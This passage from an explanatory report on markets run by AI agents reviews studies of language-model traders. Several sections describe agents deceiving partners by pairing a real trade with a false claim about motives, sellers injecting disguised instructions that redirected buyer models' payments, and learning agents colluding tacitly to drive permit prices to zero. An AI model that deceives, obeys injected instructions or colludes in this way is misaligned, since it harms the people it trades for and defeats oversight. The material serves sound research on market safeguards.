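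The market didn't collapse, and Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken". The 13.3% is only the damage beyond what simple saboteurs cause, so the total damage compared with a market without attackers is unknown. The first version of the prompt raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Each version was run only once, so it is hard to tell how much of either figure is due to chance. Ng and Shen's definition of robustness also requires a comparison with an unprotected market under the same attack, but they report the language-model attacks only for markets with mediation.

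The public ledger helped against some lies, because honest agents could look up past trades and mostly ignored claims that the record contradicted. The most effective messages mentioned a real trade and then made a claim about the partner's motives. An honest agent could confirm the trade but not the motive, and the true detail made the claim harder to dismiss. A detector that compared messages with the ledger would also have missed these claims, so a stake that depended on it would not have deterred them.

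### Manipulating language-model buyers

Sellers can also use messages to target weaknesses in the buyer's model. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in *Magentic Marketplace* where assistants bought meals or building services for customers from agents representing businesses. The businesses tried false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors, and text disguised as instructions to the buyer's model. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

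These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strongest disguised instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, disguised instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. False credentials and made-up claims of popularity also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

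All the models tested favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions, so resistance to manipulation did not protect against this bias. GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. The order of search results affected the leading models much less, but Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical businesses 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

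Bansal and colleagues warn that a bias towards early offers rewards fast replies over good ones. How much this harms buyers is uncertain. If the competing offers were as alike as the businesses in the search test, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first. In a token market, though, the seller that replies first may be the one that did not check its information. An operator could reduce the problem by holding offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order.

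Buyers also did worse when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. A seller might therefore profit from flooding a market with poor offers, even if nobody accepts them.

The tests cover only models released up to autumn 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Resistance to manipulation differed so much between models that these results are a poor guide to their successors. Newer models may still prefer the first offer, since every model tested did, but confirming this would require new tests.

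### Harms that the price leaves out

Some trades benefit both the buyer and the seller but harm someone else. Suppose the blue robot has noticed when each house on Mill Lane is empty and sells the list to a burglar. The list is accurate, so checking it against later evidence would not lead to slashing. A payment based on marginal value would reward the robot, because the formula counts only what the information is worth to the receiver. Selling private data can also harm someone outside the trade. For example, an insurer might buy a record of medicine deliveries and use it to raise the patient's premium.

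Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) surveys ways to make learning agents pay for them. One is to tax each unit of harm, which requires an authority to estimate the harm and collect the tax. Another is to issue a fixed number of permits and let agents trade them, so that the authority sets only the total amount of harm and trading determines the price.

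The survey's main proposal extends the VCG payment from auctions to actions of any kind. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible combination of the agents' actions. The operator carries out the combination a* with the highest total value and charges agent i

pᵢ = max_a Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*)

where v_j(a) is the value that agent j reports for combination a. As in DALA, this is the loss that agent i's presence causes the others.

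Suppose the list of empty houses is worth 30 tokens to the buyer, selling it costs the robot nothing, and an agent represents the residents.

| Harm to residents | Operator's decision | Buyer pays | Residents pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Allow the sale | 20 | 0 |
| 500 | Block the sale | 0 | 30 |

In the first case, the buyer pays the operator exactly for the harm, and the residents get nothing. In the second, the residents have to pay 30 tokens to prevent a burglary, because their objection costs the buyer 30. Ng and colleagues point out a similar oddity in their example of a sale, where an owner has to pay to keep something it already owns. Their suggested remedies require the operator to subsidise trades. The formula also counts the burglar's gain as a benefit like any other, so it can't replace a ban.

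To use this method, an operator would first have to know who might be harmed and make sure each of them had an agent reporting for them. These agents would have to work out how every combination of actions would affect them, now and later. The survey's proof that honest reporting is best assumes that they know exactly how their environment responds to actions and that all other agents report honestly. Ng and colleagues call these assumptions extreme and cite research showing that honesty is harder to guarantee when agents are still learning their own values.

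Reports about harm can themselves be private. A resident who reports how much harm it would do to reveal when the house is empty may also show that there is something to steal. One version in the survey adds randomness to the operator's decision, so that it discloses little about any one agent's report.

Collusion can also undermine these charges. The survey simulates two oil refineries that bid for 15,000 pollution permits a day in second-price auctions. When each refinery bid what the next batch of permits was worth to it, the permits sold for about $750 each. When learning agents tried to maximise their own refinery's profit, the price fell to about $100. Agents that learned from the refineries' joint profit drove the price to zero, although they exchanged no messages and saw only how many permits each had won.

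The limit on pollution still held in all these cases, but at a price of zero the permits raised no money to compensate anyone. The researchers gave the last pair a shared goal, which separate owners wouldn't normally do. However, payments like those Kolumbus and colleagues studied could give separate owners a reason to act as if they shared a goal.

The operator also needs the power to decide what the agents do. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fundamental way to enforce their mechanism outside platforms built for it. If the blue robot can sell its list somewhere else, the charge has no effect.

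### Who should police the market?

Ruan proposes a separation of powers for software agents, arguing that no single agent should plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. One branch sets the rules and limits of each task in smart contracts. A second carries out the task inside secure hardware. A third checks the output before the system releases it or does anything irreversible, and refers disputes to the "Judicial DAO". The red robot would have no say in what counts as a false report or in whether its own report about Mill Lane was false.

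Ruan describes the technical system in detail, including eight types of smart contract, and follows a cross-border financial settlement through it as a design exercise, without testing it on working agents. The proposal relies on staking, slashing and a tax on dominant participants, but leaves "token-economic mechanism design" and running the infrastructure at scale to future research. The mechanism design work would have to prove that agents gain more by following the rules than by breaking them.

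Separate branches help only if separate parties control them. One firm could use Sybil identities to enter all three, and if voting power depended on tokens, a few holders could control the court if stake were as concentrated as Bittensor's. The design might also miss the payments between bidders in the traffic-report auction. Each bid is valid, so a branch that checks outputs would find nothing wrong unless it could also see those payments.

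The case for self-regulation is that participants know their own trade and can act quickly and cheaply. In Ng and Shen's simulation, the agents proposed and voted on the mediator's rules, and honest agents gained 21% more under mediation than under the automatic regulator. But leaving punishment to individual agents worked badly, because few would pay to punish a cheat when everyone shared the benefit.

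The regulator in that simulation still raised honest agents' gains by 7% over communication alone, and it produced the most equal distribution of any mechanism. But it saw every trade and could collect fines automatically, which a real authority could not. A real authority would also struggle to keep up with agents that trade thousands of times an hour across several countries.

The case for an outside authority is strongest when the people harmed have no vote in the market. The bidders in the traffic-report auction have no reason to stop payments that benefit both of them, and the residents of Mill Lane may never learn that anyone sold the list. An authority can ban such sales, find out who owns an account and demand records from outside the platform. Competition law already limits payments between rival firms. Kolumbus and colleagues warn that agents with their own funds might make such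 payments whenever this improves their results, which raises the question of who is responsible.

One existing example is on blockchains, where trading bots pay to have their transactions carried out first. This is widespread and largely unregulated, although some of the strategies it makes possible would be illegal in traditional markets. European and British financial regulators have reviewed the practice.

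It therefore seems reasonable to let the participants set rules about delivery and cheating, and to have an outside authority deal with harm to everyone else. For auctions, the authority could start by requiring owners to disclose payments between bidders. A public ledger would reveal some of these payments, but not bank transfers between the firms that own the robots.
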